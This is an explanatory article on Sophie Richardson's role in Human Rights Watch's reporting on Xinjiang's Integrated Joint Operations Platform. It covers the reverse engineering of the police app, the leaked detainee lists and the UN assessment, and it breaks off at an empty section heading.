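# Sophie Richardson and Human Rights Watch's reporting on Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

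## Sophie Richardson, Human Rights Watch and policing in Xinjiang

Sophie Richardson is a scholar of Chinese politics and a human rights advocate. From 2006 to 2023 she was China director at Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation that investigates abuses and presses governments to end them. During that time it published a series of findings about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live. The IJOP gathers information about residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate, some of whom end up in detention. Richardson presented these findings to the US Senate in June 2019, though her colleague Maya Wang had done most of the investigating.

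Richardson studied at Oberlin College and earned a doctorate at the University of Virginia. She first went to China in August 1989, two months after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. For three decades she lived in or often travelled to Beijing, Hong Kong, Kunming and Nanjing, until the Chinese government sanctioned her in July 2021. Her book *China, Cambodia, and the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence* (2009) is a study of Chinese foreign policy since 1954. After leaving Human Rights Watch, she spent 2024 as a visiting scholar at Stanford University. Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2025), a coalition of Chinese and international rights groups, then named her co-executive director from 2 January 2025, a post she shares with its founding director, Renee Xia. She still held the post in May 2026, when she spoke in *No Deals without Freedom* (Richardson, 2026) for 1,451 political prisoners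 whom the coalition counts as still in detention.

### Who did the research

The main publication on the IJOP is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a May 2019 report on the phone app that officials use with the system. According to its acknowledgments, Wang, then senior China researcher, researched and wrote the report, and Richardson edited it. Seamus Tuohy, the organisation's information security director, guided the reverse engineering of the app, which means taking the finished program apart to learn how it works from its code and screens. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, carried out this work, starting in late 2018.

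Others had smaller roles. Greg Walton, an independent specialist in Chinese surveillance, gave unpaid technical advice throughout the project and commented on an early version, as did a second outside reviewer who did not want to be named. Two of the organisation's lawyers checked the text. The technical claims are based on Cure53's assessment and on dozens of screenshots generated from the app's code, so these and Wang's reading of the material are better sources for checking the claims than Richardson's later summary.

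Human Rights Watch divided its press work in the same way. Wang is the only staff member quoted in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*, the news release of 26 February 2018 that first described the IJOP. She is again the person quoted in the release for the 2019 report, and has since become deputy director of the organisation's Asia division. Human Rights Watch quoted Richardson on a broader subject in September 2018, when it published a long report on detention and repression across Xinjiang.

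When Richardson testified before the Senate, Senator Ted Cruz told her that "your colleagues" had reverse-engineered the app (Office of Sen. Cruz, *We Must Begin to Rethink the Assumptions That Have Guided U.S. Policies*, 2019). He had the credit nearly right, omitting only the firm in Berlin, but he wrongly called the surveillance app a censorship app. Richardson's written testimony credits "Human Rights Watch" as a whole. That is normal for someone speaking for an organisation, but a reader who knows the findings only from her testimony could easily take her for the investigator.

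### What the China director does

The fullest description of Richardson's job is in Human Rights Watch's *China Director*, a vacancy notice from just after she left, with a closing date of 1 November 2023. According to the notice, the director supervises the China team and edits its reports, press releases and opinion pieces. The director also helps design research projects, raises money, maintains contacts with governments and UN agencies, and testifies in parliamentary hearings. The purpose of the contacts and testimony is to use the organisation's research "to influence decision makers around the world".

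The 2023 notice does not prove what Richardson's work involved in 2019, but it is consistent with Human Rights Watch's *Sophie Richardson*, the staff biography from her years there. The biography says she oversaw research and advocacy on China and testified to the Canadian and European parliaments and both houses of the US Congress. "Edited" therefore probably understates her part a little, since whoever runs the team has a say in which investigations happen. But the acknowledgments do not credit her with any part in disassembling the app or interpreting its code.

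Richardson wrote about Xinjiang under her own name, including in an April 2017 dispatch on the authorities' ban on many Muslim baby names. Her part in the IJOP reporting came mostly after publication. The report on the IJOP app came out on 2 May 2019, and five weeks later she appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. She was a witness again on 10 December, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Authoritarianism with Chinese Characteristics* (2019), the record of a subcommittee hearing on religious and political rights in China.

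### Xinjiang under the Strike Hard Campaign

Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim peoples who speak Turkic languages live in Xinjiang alongside Han Chinese, the majority in China as a whole. Human Rights Watch calls these peoples Turkic Muslims. It put their number at 11 million in February 2018 and at 13 million in May 2019.

The region has seen violence, including riots in its capital, Urumqi, in 2009 and the bombing of a market there in 2014. In May 2014 the government began what it calls the Strike Hard Campaign, officially against terrorism, and in March 2019 it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Outsiders can check little of this because the government controls information about the attacks. It also defines extremism so broadly that an "abnormal" beard can count. Human Rights Watch believes that in practice the campaign reaches anyone officials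 suspect of political disloyalty, which could be any Uyghur. In September 2018 it wrote that formal arrests in the region had roughly tripled compared with the previous five years, based on official figures and estimates by Chinese Human Rights Defenders, the group Richardson now helps to run.

In August 2016 Chen Quanguo arrived from Tibet as Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary, the most powerful post in the region. He brought with him a dense network of street-corner police posts, and a year later he was demanding surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled". Human Rights Watch describes a sharp rise in repression after his arrival, but it also reports that officials were sending people to camps from about April 2016, before he arrived.

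These are the political education camps, where the authorities hold and indoctrinate people without charge or trial. They are separate from Xinjiang's prisons and pretrial detention centres, which are part of the formal justice system. The camps have no basis in Chinese law, and detainees have no sentence and no right to a lawyer.

In February 2018 Human Rights Watch estimated that the authorities had sent "tens of thousands" of people to the camps since about April 2016. In May 2019 it wrote that, by credible estimates, the camps held up to one million. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the camps grew tenfold or more in fifteen months. The first was the organisation's own estimate of everyone sent to the camps over nearly two years, while the second was an upper bound, cited from others, on the number inside at one time. The camps may well have grown in between,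 but some of the increase could reflect how much more outsiders knew by 2019.

Household registration and the national identity card are ordinary parts of Chinese administration that matter a good deal for the IJOP. Household registration, or *hukou*, ties each Chinese citizen to a place. Under Mao Zedong, the police could detain anyone they found outside that place. Most such controls lapsed after the economic reforms of 1979, when factories and building sites needed workers who could move, but they have returned in a new form in Xinjiang. According to official reports, one purpose of the IJOP is to monitor people who "float", meaning those who live away from their registered home or have travelled abroad. The identity card makes this monitoring practical because residents of Xinjiang have to show it at checkpoints, at petrol stations and even to buy a knife.

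The authorities also gather information through home visits. Under a programme called *fanghuiju*, a contraction of a slogan about visiting the people, benefiting them and winning their hearts, they have sent some 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to call on households. Human Rights Watch dated the programme's start to 2013 in its first release and to 2014 in its later report. Officials may visit families they consider untrustworthy every day, and others every two months. They ask about relatives, relations with the neighbours and the household's "ideological situation", and type the answers into phone apps. In October 2016 the authorities added a scheme under which officials regularly stay in Turkic Muslims' homes. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse.

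The cadres who visit families are under pressure too, because the Strike Hard Campaign also targets officials it deems disloyal. A cadre who skimps on the work takes a personal risk, and the risk is greatest for those who belong to a minority. Much of the IJOP's data comes from cadres sitting in families' homes with a phone and a list of questions, though descriptions of the system can make it sound fully automated.

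### The IJOP and its supplier

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) belongs to the Public Security Bureau, Xinjiang's police. Its central system, meaning the servers and the analysis that runs on them, receives data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, official records and the visiting officials. When the system picks out a person, vehicle or event for checking, it issues a notice, or flag. Officials receive tasks and send back information through the IJOP app on their phones. In 2018 Human Rights Watch called this predictive policing, the use of data to decide in advance whom or where the police should check. Police procurement notices mention the platform from August 2016. Kashgar, in the south-west of the region, seems to have been among the first areas where it was complete and in regular use. The supplier is a subsidiary of China Electronics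 Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch learned about the platform from official documents, people who saw it in use, and the app, but never had access to the central system.

CETC's role is better documented than most of what happens inside the IJOP. The procurement notices list Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi, a wholly owned CETC subsidiary, as the supplier. In March 2016 CETC announced that it had won a government contract for a program that would collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. Human Rights Watch mentions the announcement as background to the IJOP. If that program was the IJOP, it was under way five months before Chen took over the region.

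Another company, Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering, developed the app. The investigators identified it from a copyright line in the app and from the app's digital certificate, which matched that of an app the company had officially released. CETC wholly owned Hebei Far East when the company built the app. It sold the company in 2017, but two CETC research institutes still held nearly 40 per cent between them, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker and another CETC subsidiary, won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment to the IJOP. In August 2018, the US Commerce Department put CETC and the app's developer on its export control list, on the ground that they posed a risk to national security. Human Rights Watch sent questions to the chairmen of both companies but had received no answer when it published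 its report.

The platform's name, like its contractor, links it to the military. "Integrated joint operations" is a doctrine of the Chinese armed forces under which separate units use the same surveillance and intelligence data. Human Rights Watch took the use of this term and the technology behind it as a sign that policing in Xinjiang follows a military model.

### The main publications

- **26 February 2018:** Human Rights Watch's first release on the IJOP, which draws on procurement notices, official reports and interviews.
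- **9 September 2018:** *Eradicating Ideological Viruses*, Human Rights Watch's report on repression in Xinjiang, for which it interviewed 58 former residents. Wang later used some of these interviews in the app report.
- **2 May 2019:** *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the analysis of the IJOP app.
- **5 June 2019:** Richardson (2019), in *Rule by Fear*, her written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, covers surveillance across China and gives the IJOP app a short passage.
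- **December 2020:** Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), on a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture.

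## What documents, witnesses and a leaked detainee list showed

Human Rights Watch's February 2018 release on the IJOP relied on documents and interviews because it came out months before Cure53 began reverse engineering the app. Such sources reveal little about how the central system analyses data. They reveal much more about what officials do once they have a name, and therefore about whether being flagged can lead to detention.

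### What goes in

Human Rights Watch explained in the 2018 release that the procurement notices list the IJOP's "sensors". Some of the cameras have facial recognition or night vision, and some are in places the police consider sensitive, including schools, supermarkets and the homes of religious figures. Wifi sniffers collect the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints and gated housing compounds send in identity card numbers and number plates, and vehicle checkpoints receive real-time "predictive warnings" so that officers know whom to stop. According to official reports, the system also draws on records the state already held on health, family planning, banking, vehicles and court cases. These documents show what the police ordered or said they had, but they don't prove that every part worked.

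Officials making home visits have to report anything "unusual". One interviewee said that owning many books would count, unless the owner had a ready explanation such as being a teacher. A businessman from Urumqi shared a form that he had to fill in for the IJOP in 2017. He had to state how many times a day he prayed, which mosque he went to and whether he had visited any of 26 "sensitive" countries. He also had to state whether he was a Uyghur, whether the IJOP had flagged him before and whether the authorities considered him "trustworthy". The system therefore collected ethnicity as a separate piece of data, though the form doesn't show how much weight the central system gives it.

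Another interviewee had seen the IJOP on computers in a neighbourhood committee's office several times over the previous year. He said it had an entry for every Uyghur in the district, listing their occupation, relatives, foreign travel and whether they were trusted, detained or in political education. Detainees and people the authorities did not trust appeared in different colours.

The 2018 evidence is weakest on what causes the IJOP to flag someone. In August 2017 a team of visiting officials posted that the system had picked out villagers who, "without reason", had let their phones be cut off by not paying the bill. The team also mentioned people whose calls "involve terrorism and violence". The most concrete example comes from an October 2016 press article about an unnamed "big data platform" in Jiashi County, Kashgar prefecture, that may or may not have been the IJOP. A police researcher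 explained in the article that if someone who usually buys 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly buys 15, officers will visit to check what it is for. If they find nothing wrong, they record that and lower the alert level.

Human Rights Watch also found academic articles on predictive policing by researchers at CETC, a police university and a Xinjiang police unit. One considers whether a person's electricity use is unusual and describes an official police list of 75 signs of "religious extremism", such as storing large amounts of food at home. The articles show what people close to the project were considering, but not which of these ideas the central system used, which supports Maya Wang's description of the program as a "black box".

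### From a flag to a detention

According to official and state media reports, the IJOP regularly sends lists of names to police, Communist Party and government officials, who are supposed to act on them the same day, if necessary by visiting the people listed. Officials weigh the system's data with other information, such as how a person behaves at "study meetings". According to two work reports by visiting teams, officials should then take into custody everyone "who ought to be taken".

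Two people told Human Rights Watch that they had watched the IJOP interface produce lists of people for the police to round up. One had heard police say that some of the people listed would be sent to detention or political education. The other said more generally that "those pushed by IJOP" were detained and investigated for no fixed period, and could then be sent to prison or to more political education.

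An official post on the messaging service WeChat supports the witnesses' accounts. It concerned Uyghur officials whom the Party suspected of being "two-faced", meaning secretly disloyal. The authorities used the IJOP to analyse them "again" and then sent them to the county's training centre, one of the camps. The post is valuable evidence because the people who wrote it had no motive to embarrass the system. It also suggests that officials sometimes used the IJOP to confirm suspicions they already had.

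By early 2018, Human Rights Watch had two eyewitnesses and a few official remarks. That was enough to support its claim that the authorities detained some of the people the system named, but not to estimate how many.

### The Aksu List

Much more detailed evidence came from a spreadsheet called "List of IJOP Trainees". An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia's Uyghur Service in late 2018, and the broadcaster passed it to Human Rights Watch in August 2020. It lists more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture. Each entry includes a detention date, a facility or cell number, the batch in which the IJOP flagged the person, and the reason for detention, seldom longer than a sentence or two. Human Rights Watch is confident that all of them are Uyghurs, about half of them women. When it published its analysis in December 2020, it withheld the exact place and dates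 to protect the source.

A spreadsheet is easy to fabricate, so the list's credibility depends largely on how it was checked. Uyghurs abroad who came from the area recognised 18 people on the list as immediate relatives. Human Rights Watch found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on WeChat, and most of those accounts had photos, names and locations consistent with Uyghurs from Aksu. The same source had supplied recordings from inside a detention facility, and their embedded coordinates matched a complex that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had already identified as a camp. Two outside experts on Xinjiang also judged the list authentic.

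Other checks were less conclusive. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers appeared on an official court blacklist. That would mean little by itself, but the rate was about the same as for the Karakax List, another leaked file on detainees. A search for court verdicts on 20 people with recorded crimes found nothing, but the database is far from complete. Together, the checks make a forgery very unlikely, though they do not confirm the reason given in each of the list's 2,000 rows.

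Human Rights Watch obtained outside confirmation of one entry by calling a foreign number on the list. The woman who answered was the sister of a detainee it calls Ms. T. According to the entry, the IJOP had flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from that number in March 2017, which the system had timed to the second. The sister said that police had interrogated Ms. T at about the time of the recorded detention and had asked specifically about the sister because she lived abroad. The sister has had no direct contact with her family in Xinjiang since. She heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends, and she believes the work is forced. Of all the cases in the testimony and records that Human Rights Watch has published on the IJOP, this one comes closest to documenting every step from a piece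 of data to a detention.

Most people on the list had come under suspicion because of their relationships or communications, or because they were related to, travelled with or stayed with someone the authorities distrusted. The other reasons cover a great deal of ordinary life:

- **Religion:** studying the Quran without state permission, wearing a veil or a long beard, or going on pilgrimage to Mecca without approval.
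- **Phones and software:** using Skype, a virtual private network or the file-sharing app Zapya, or switching off a phone repeatedly.
- **Travel:** visiting Turkey or Kyrgyzstan, but also visiting Beijing or Urumqi. Officials detained one woman for going once to Kashgar and staying one night in Hotan, both in 2013.
- **Character and age:** "unstable thoughts", "complex social ties", or simply being young and not trusted.

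The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about a tenth of the people on the list, a little over 200, but did not accuse any of them of committing, supporting or plotting violence. About four in five of them were detained because a relative had downloaded or shared forbidden material or had been detained for terrorism or extremism. The remaining fifth, roughly 40 people or 2 per cent of the list, had supposedly downloaded or shared such material themselves.

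Human Rights Watch describes one column of the leaked list as what "appears to be" the officials' reasons for detaining each person. These reasons may not match the IJOP's rules for flagging people. One man's entry mentions that he studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. These details must have come from old files, informants or questions during a visit, not from wifi sniffers, and officials may well have added them after the IJOP flagged him. The detentions also begin in mid-2016, around the time of the first procurement notices, so it is not clear that a working platform picked out the earliest detainees.

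Human Rights Watch concluded that the "vast majority" of people the IJOP flags are detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The list supports this for the people on it, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because it includes only people who were detained. It omits people in Aksu whom the system flagged but officials left alone, and any dangerous people the system missed.

### What officials did with a flag

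In mid-2019 Human Rights Watch spoke with an official who helped carry out the IJOP's work. The official said that at first, the village committee and the police would take into custody anyone whom officials marked as suspicious when evaluating a flag. Later, officials rarely marked anyone. When sent to check on a villager the system had lost track of, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields for the last few days. Once he said yes, they would enter in the app that everything was fine. The official said there were too many checks to do them all seriously, and that "everyone wants to leave".

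Officials handled the step from flag to detention using a form, so it was not automatic, though pressure on them sometimes made it nearly so. The same flag could have different results in 2017 and 2019.

The official also said that, to meet arrest quotas, officials arrested people who quarrelled with neighbours, fought in the street, drank or were lazy, and accused them of extremism. If this was common, many detentions did not begin with the IJOP, and the share that did is unknown. One official's account can't settle the question, but it is a good reason not to assume that the IJOP led to most detentions.

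When the list came out, Wang said that technology was "turbocharging" the repression and that predictive policing platforms were "really just a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for it. Both can be true, since a system based on bad science can still produce names quickly. Ms. T's case fits the first description better, and the quotas fit the second.

### The government's case

The Chinese government defends its policies in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. It says separatists and extremists carried out thousands of attacks there between 1990 and 2016, and that there have been none since. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, cites these claims in its assessment of Xinjiang, along with official counts of 1,588 "violent and terrorist gangs" destroyed and 2,052 explosive devices seized from 2014 onward. The government says it punishes serious offenders through the courts and treats minor cases leniently,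 with education in the camps, which it calls vocational education and training centres. The authorities say systems like the IJOP keep the region safe by targeting criminals "with precision".

The absence of attacks, if true, is the strongest part of this case, but the IJOP arrived together with thousands of police posts and mass detention, so nobody can say what the platform contributed. The specific successes that police had publicised for it by February 2018, finding a petty thief and someone involved in an unlawful financial transaction, were modest.

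Wang answered in 2018 that a government trying to prevent real crime could train its police and prosecutors properly and give defence lawyers more power. The Aksu List later gave her a better reply to the claim of precision. For example, officials sent one man on the list to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". Human Rights Watch also objected on legal grounds that would hold even if every flag were accurate. China's constitution requires a court or the procuratorate, the state prosecution agency, to approve all arrests, and neither seems to have been involved in these detentions.

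### The UN assessment and China's reply

OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022. Its staff studied official documents, satellite images and leaked files, and interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region, 26 of whom said they had been detainees or had worked in facilities there since 2016. A short passage on the IJOP describes a police platform that stores data on people and can flag them for potential detention. OHCHR found signs of a "consistent pattern" of surveillance in which the authorities can automatically detect behaviour such as downloading Islamic religious material or contacting people abroad. Police then follow up and may send the person to a camp.

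OHCHR's account of the IJOP is only partly independent confirmation, because it drew on Human Rights Watch's own analysis of the app as well as on police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists had published in 2019. OHCHR could not verify all the leaked documents it consulted, and it said it had not used any of them as the sole source for a finding.

More than a third of its interviewees had never told their stories publicly. Some former detainees said officials had sent them to a camp for travelling, having foreign connections or downloading WhatsApp. Others learned only that they were on a list, or that there was a quota to fill, which matches what the 2018 witnesses and the official had described. None of the former detainees said they could leave, although the government had claimed that people in the centres could quit at any time.

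OHCHR also judged the Karakax List highly likely to be authentic. It lists 311 people and gives reasons for detention such as having too many children or applying for a passport and then not leaving the country. It dates from around June 2019 and records whether officials thought each detainee should stay in custody. Because it mentions the IJOP repeatedly, Human Rights Watch believes the system influenced decisions about release as well as detention.

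China rejected the whole assessment. Liu Yuyin, a spokesperson for its mission to the UN in Geneva, said it was based on a "presumption of guilt" and on lies by "anti-China forces", the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported. Two years earlier, Human Rights Watch had accused the authorities in Xinjiang of presuming guilt. The government also issued a 131-page document in reply, with a detailed chronology of extremist activity in the region, according to the Macau Daily Times news report *Human rights*.

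### Whether the system still runs

The 2020 release on the Aksu List contains evidence from 2018 and 2019 that officials were putting the IJOP to new uses. They used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and in Turpan to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows CETC supplying an IJOP to Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live, for 281 million yuan (nearly US$43 million).

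The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch wrote that mass surveillance in Xinjiang continues and that hundreds of thousands of Turkic Muslims remain in prison, though some camps appear to have closed, but it did not mention the IJOP. The government has said since 2019 that all the camps are shut, which OHCHR could not confirm. If they are, people flagged by the IJOP can no longer be sent to a camp, but they could still be imprisoned.

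The largest recent study of what the authorities are buying is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), written for the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group in Washington. It covers Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong and uses more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and selected records containing at least two of them. The search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026).

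Kondi found that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions and are acquiring biometric technology that uses AI. In Xinjiang, however, the police are the listed buyer in only 55 of the 368 contracts, about 15 per cent, so other bodies must also be buying much of the equipment. Hikvision, which won an IJOP equipment contract in 2017, remains a major manufacturer. The study's summary mentions predictive policing platforms in general but doesn't name the IJOP. The omission shows little, because C4ADS acknowledges that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites, and police who already have a platform don't need to advertise for a new one.

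Xinjiang also has the computing capacity. A separate C4ADS (2026) study of government documents from 2024 and 2025 found that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres in the region and serves military or intelligence bodies. The police seem unlikely to have abandoned the IJOP while the authorities keep buying the kind of equipment that feeds it data. This is an inference from purchases, though, and the system could now have a different name or be part of a larger one.

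## What the code of the police app showed

The 2018 documents and witnesses showed what could happen to people the IJOP flagged, but revealed little about why it flagged them. The app was a better source on this because it contained the forms and menus officials use to receive and respond to tasks. In Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), Maya Wang compared taking the app apart to obtaining a police manual. Like a manual, the app doesn't show how closely officials follow it.

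### Reading the app without logging in

Wang came across the app in early 2018 while looking for information on the IJOP. Anyone could download it then. Her copy was version 2.1.2.7762, dated 20 November 2017, about eleven months after the first release. The app disappeared from app stores later in 2018, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*.

At first Wang had only files of Chinese phrases from the code, such as "religious atmosphere" and "package delivery", and couldn't tell how they fitted together. Cure53, whose team couldn't read Chinese, then spent ten days on the app in late 2018, paid by the Open Technology Fund, an internet freedom organisation financed by the US government. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) describes how the firm turned the app back into readable code and repackaged it so that Wang, who couldn't read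 code, could open screens directly in Chinese or English. Some of the Chinese was still unclear to Wang, who had to ask an informant in Xinjiang about a phrase referring to followers of the "Six Lines". The informant explained that it meant religious scholars the authorities consider threatening.

The team had no username or password and never connected to the servers, partly to avoid alerting whoever ran them. Some screens therefore stayed blank or crashed the app, and the investigators had to work out from the code what an official would see. They showed the rebuilt screens to a source for the 2018 release who knew the app, and he recognised it. His recognition is good evidence that the app was genuine, but he could not vouch for every function in it. Human Rights Watch said the central system remained "largely a black box".

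Cure53 graded its 24 findings by certainty. It labelled three "proven", one "evident", fifteen "assumed" and five "unclear", although its introduction counts four as proven. The three labelled "proven" are that the app records blood type and political views, receives electricity data from headquarters, and lets officials report suspicious tools. "Assumed" means that Cure53 saw signs of a human rights violation without knowing the wider context. It measured violations against the European Convention on Human Rights, which doesn't bind China, and left the final legal judgment to others. The grades are therefore more useful as a guide to how firmly the code supports each finding than as legal judgments. Human Rights Watch's May 2019 report doesn't use the grades and instead marks uncertainty with words like "appears" and "suggests", which are easy to miss.

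### What officials record

Officials use the app to collect personal data, file reports and carry out investigative missions. When collecting data, an official first chooses the setting: a home visit, the street, a political education camp, registration for foreign travel, or contact with someone from Xinjiang who lives elsewhere in China. Officials with higher access can also select an option for foreigners who have entered the region. The official then enters details such as the person's height, blood type and political affiliation. The app sends this data to the central system, which links it to the person's identity card number.

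Officials file a report when they themselves find a person, vehicle, object or event suspicious. They describe it, give the location and any identifying numbers, and can add photos or recordings.

The 36 person types are on a second page of the data collection form, which the investigators could read only in the code. In several settings, including the street and the camps, the app prompts the official to say whether the person belongs to one of them. The full list that Human Rights Watch published covers:

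- **Past trouble with the authorities (six types):** people released after a security-related sentence, and their families; people released after a sentence for the 2009 Urumqi riots, and their families; people who have been through political education; people serving certain minor sentences in the community; relatives of anyone sentenced to death, shot dead or killed by their own bomb; and people in three categories kept by a national security unit of the police ministry.
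- **Religion (five):** unofficial imams, people who went to Mecca without state permission, followers of the "Six Lines", people who share or receive "Wahhabism" (an ultra-conservative form of Islam), and people who collected for mosques "with enthusiasm".
- **Travel (four):** people who have returned from abroad, suddenly come home after a long absence, registered to travel abroad, or failed to tell visiting officials that they had a passport.
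- **Home and habits (ten):** people who gave up their smartphone, avoid the neighbours and seldom use the front door, suddenly sell everything and move, use an abnormal amount of electricity, have more children than the law allows, know welding and how to make explosives, or stay away from government activities. Three further types cover gaps in the records, such as a missing electricity meter number.
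- **Matters that also appear as missions (ten):** types 26 to 35, on electricity use, moving house, mismatched identities and suspicious connections.
- **Other (one).**

A household can fall under one of these types simply because a visiting official did not write down its meter number, or because the number of people at home differs from the number reported.

The 51 "suspicious" network tools are on a separate list, which officials use when filling in the form for some missions. Most are foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, and many of the rest are virtual private networks. The list also includes iMessage, which comes with every iPhone, and two entries, IPSec and L2TP, that are technical standards rather than programs. For each tool, the official notes whether the person uses it and under what account name. Cure53 thought such a report might be the basis for a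 flag, but found nothing in the code about what happens to it next.

Interviews suggest that the consequences could be serious. Inzhu, a woman living outside China, told Human Rights Watch that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during one of his trips back to Xinjiang. He told the officials that phones in the country where he lived came with it installed, and she sent him the receipt they asked for. Soon afterwards, the authorities took him to a political education camp.

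### What the central system sends

The central system starts an investigative mission by assigning an official a person, vehicle or event to look into, with a description of the problem. The official investigates and sends back a form. Developers had left two mock examples in the code. One describes a suspicious man with a stock Chinese name who shows "strong religiousness" and keeps appearing in inappropriate places. The other asks the official to find out whether a man with a Uyghur name still lives in Urumqi.

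Some missions concern mismatched identities. In July 2016 petrol stations in Xinjiang began requiring drivers to swipe their identity cards while equipment read the number plate. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the system alerts an official, who records a reason such as a loan, a sale or a rental. The app has similar missions for phones and identity cards, though the investigators could not tell how the system knew who was using a phone.

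Others begin when a phone, identity card or vehicle goes "off-grid", meaning that the system has lost track of it. For a missing identity card, the menu of explanations includes a holiday, a hospital stay, criminal detention and political education, so the system could evidently lose track of people the authorities were holding. Another option is that the person has left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasoned that a system connected to its counterparts elsewhere in China would already have that information.

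Relationships can also lead to a mission. The app has twelve named categories of "problematic" individuals, all defined by their relationship to someone else. They include relatives of people who have opened a new phone account, who can't be contacted, or who left the country three days ago. Aylin, a student abroad, said an official phoned her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her number. Her mother was frightened and used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying it and using it to call Aylin. Nobody has shown that an IJOP alert led to these detentions, but the app prompts officials to investigate new numbers, borrowed identities and calls abroad.

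Missions under the code name "913" concern forbidden content and software on phones. A 2018 Financial Times interview, which Human Rights Watch cites, provides some corroboration from outside the app. In it, a Kashgar resident said that many people, mostly men, were in prison for "913" crimes.

Person types 26 to 35 correspond to mission categories, which makes the types and missions easy to confuse. Type 26 is a person the IJOP has flagged for electricity use. Types 27 and 28 are people who have moved out of or into an area, and types 29 to 31 are people mismatched with an identity card, phone or car. The last four are people with links to a case, to a fugitive, to someone abroad or to someone under special watch. The code doesn't show that the other 25 named types set off alerts of their own, though a few, such as going off-grid, closely resemble missions. An official can record that someone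 collected money for a mosque, but it is not known what the central system then does with that information.

### An electricity alert from start to finish

The electricity mission is the easiest to follow because the investigators could rebuild both the alert and the reply form. Human Rights Watch found that it works like this:

1. The central system picks out someone whose electricity use it considers unusual and sends an alert to an official. The alert gives the dates and the meter reading.
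2. The official investigates and chooses an explanation from a menu. The person may have bought new appliances, be renovating or be a farmer. They may have cutting tools or other equipment with no reasonable domestic use, or they may have "no explanation", which counts as suspicious. There is also an option for other reasons.
3. The official decides whether the police should carry out an "in-depth investigation" and, if so, gives the reason.
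4. The form goes back to the central system.

Cure53 noted that the official can also enter the actual meter reading if the alert was false. The app doesn't show how much electricity counts as unusual, what the police do after step 3, or why household members have to explain their power use to the state. The option for tools suggests that police are looking for bomb-making, which would be a genuine security concern. Cure53 suggested that police might justify the checks as a way to find cannabis growers or cryptocurrency miners.

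### Alerts at checkpoints

Officials at checkpoints may have much less to decide. The system can "match" people there by their identity card, face or phone. At some checkpoints, machines called "data doors" collect the identifying numbers of phones without their owners' knowledge. The source code lists three actions for a matched person: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

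Wang asked Cure53 whether officers or headquarters chose between these actions. The firm replied that headquarters appeared to set the instruction but that officers might be able to change it, and graded the finding "assumed". A fragment of code in its report seems to support the first part of that answer. If the section for immediate arrest is visible and its box is empty, the form displays a message telling the official to confirm the arrest. The fragment does not show how that instruction gets attached to a person's name. An algorithm may have attached it, or a police officer may have done so by adding a wanted person to a list.

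Alim, a former detainee, said that for a week after his release he could go anywhere, but then a match set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him they updated the list every day and advised him to avoid public places.

### Simple rules and neutral wording

Later accounts of the May 2019 report often omit its finding that much of the IJOP appears to run on if-then rules. For example, if a vehicle's driver is not its registered owner, the rule is to investigate the driver. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system may be less sophisticated than the authorities advertise, and said it was unclear how far the central system used big-data algorithms. Wang called the IJOP "crude and labor-intensive".

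This reading of the app is reasonable, though the app alone doesn't prove it. An official would see the same alert about electricity whether a fixed threshold or a statistical model had produced it. But most of the missions require only a comparison between two records, so there is no reason to assume they rely on advanced AI.

Most of the criteria do not mention ethnicity or religion. By my count of the published list, five of the 36 person types refer to religion and none names an ethnic group.

 

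The system is not neutral despite its neutral wording. The database behind the data collection form has fields for religion and for "nation", which probably means ethnic group. Some criteria, such as having been through political education or having relatives abroad, also affect Turkic Muslims more in practice. Everyone on the leaked Aksu List was apparently Uyghur.

Human Rights Watch also concluded that countering real terrorism was not a central goal of the system. The word "terrorism" seems to appear on only one form, the one for checking phones under "913". That is suggestive, but a system can search for terrorists without using the word, and some person types, such as people who know how to make explosives, plainly have a security purpose. The breadth of the other criteria supports the conclusion better, because criteria such as avoiding one's neighbours are of little use for finding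 bombers.

### Whether a human decides

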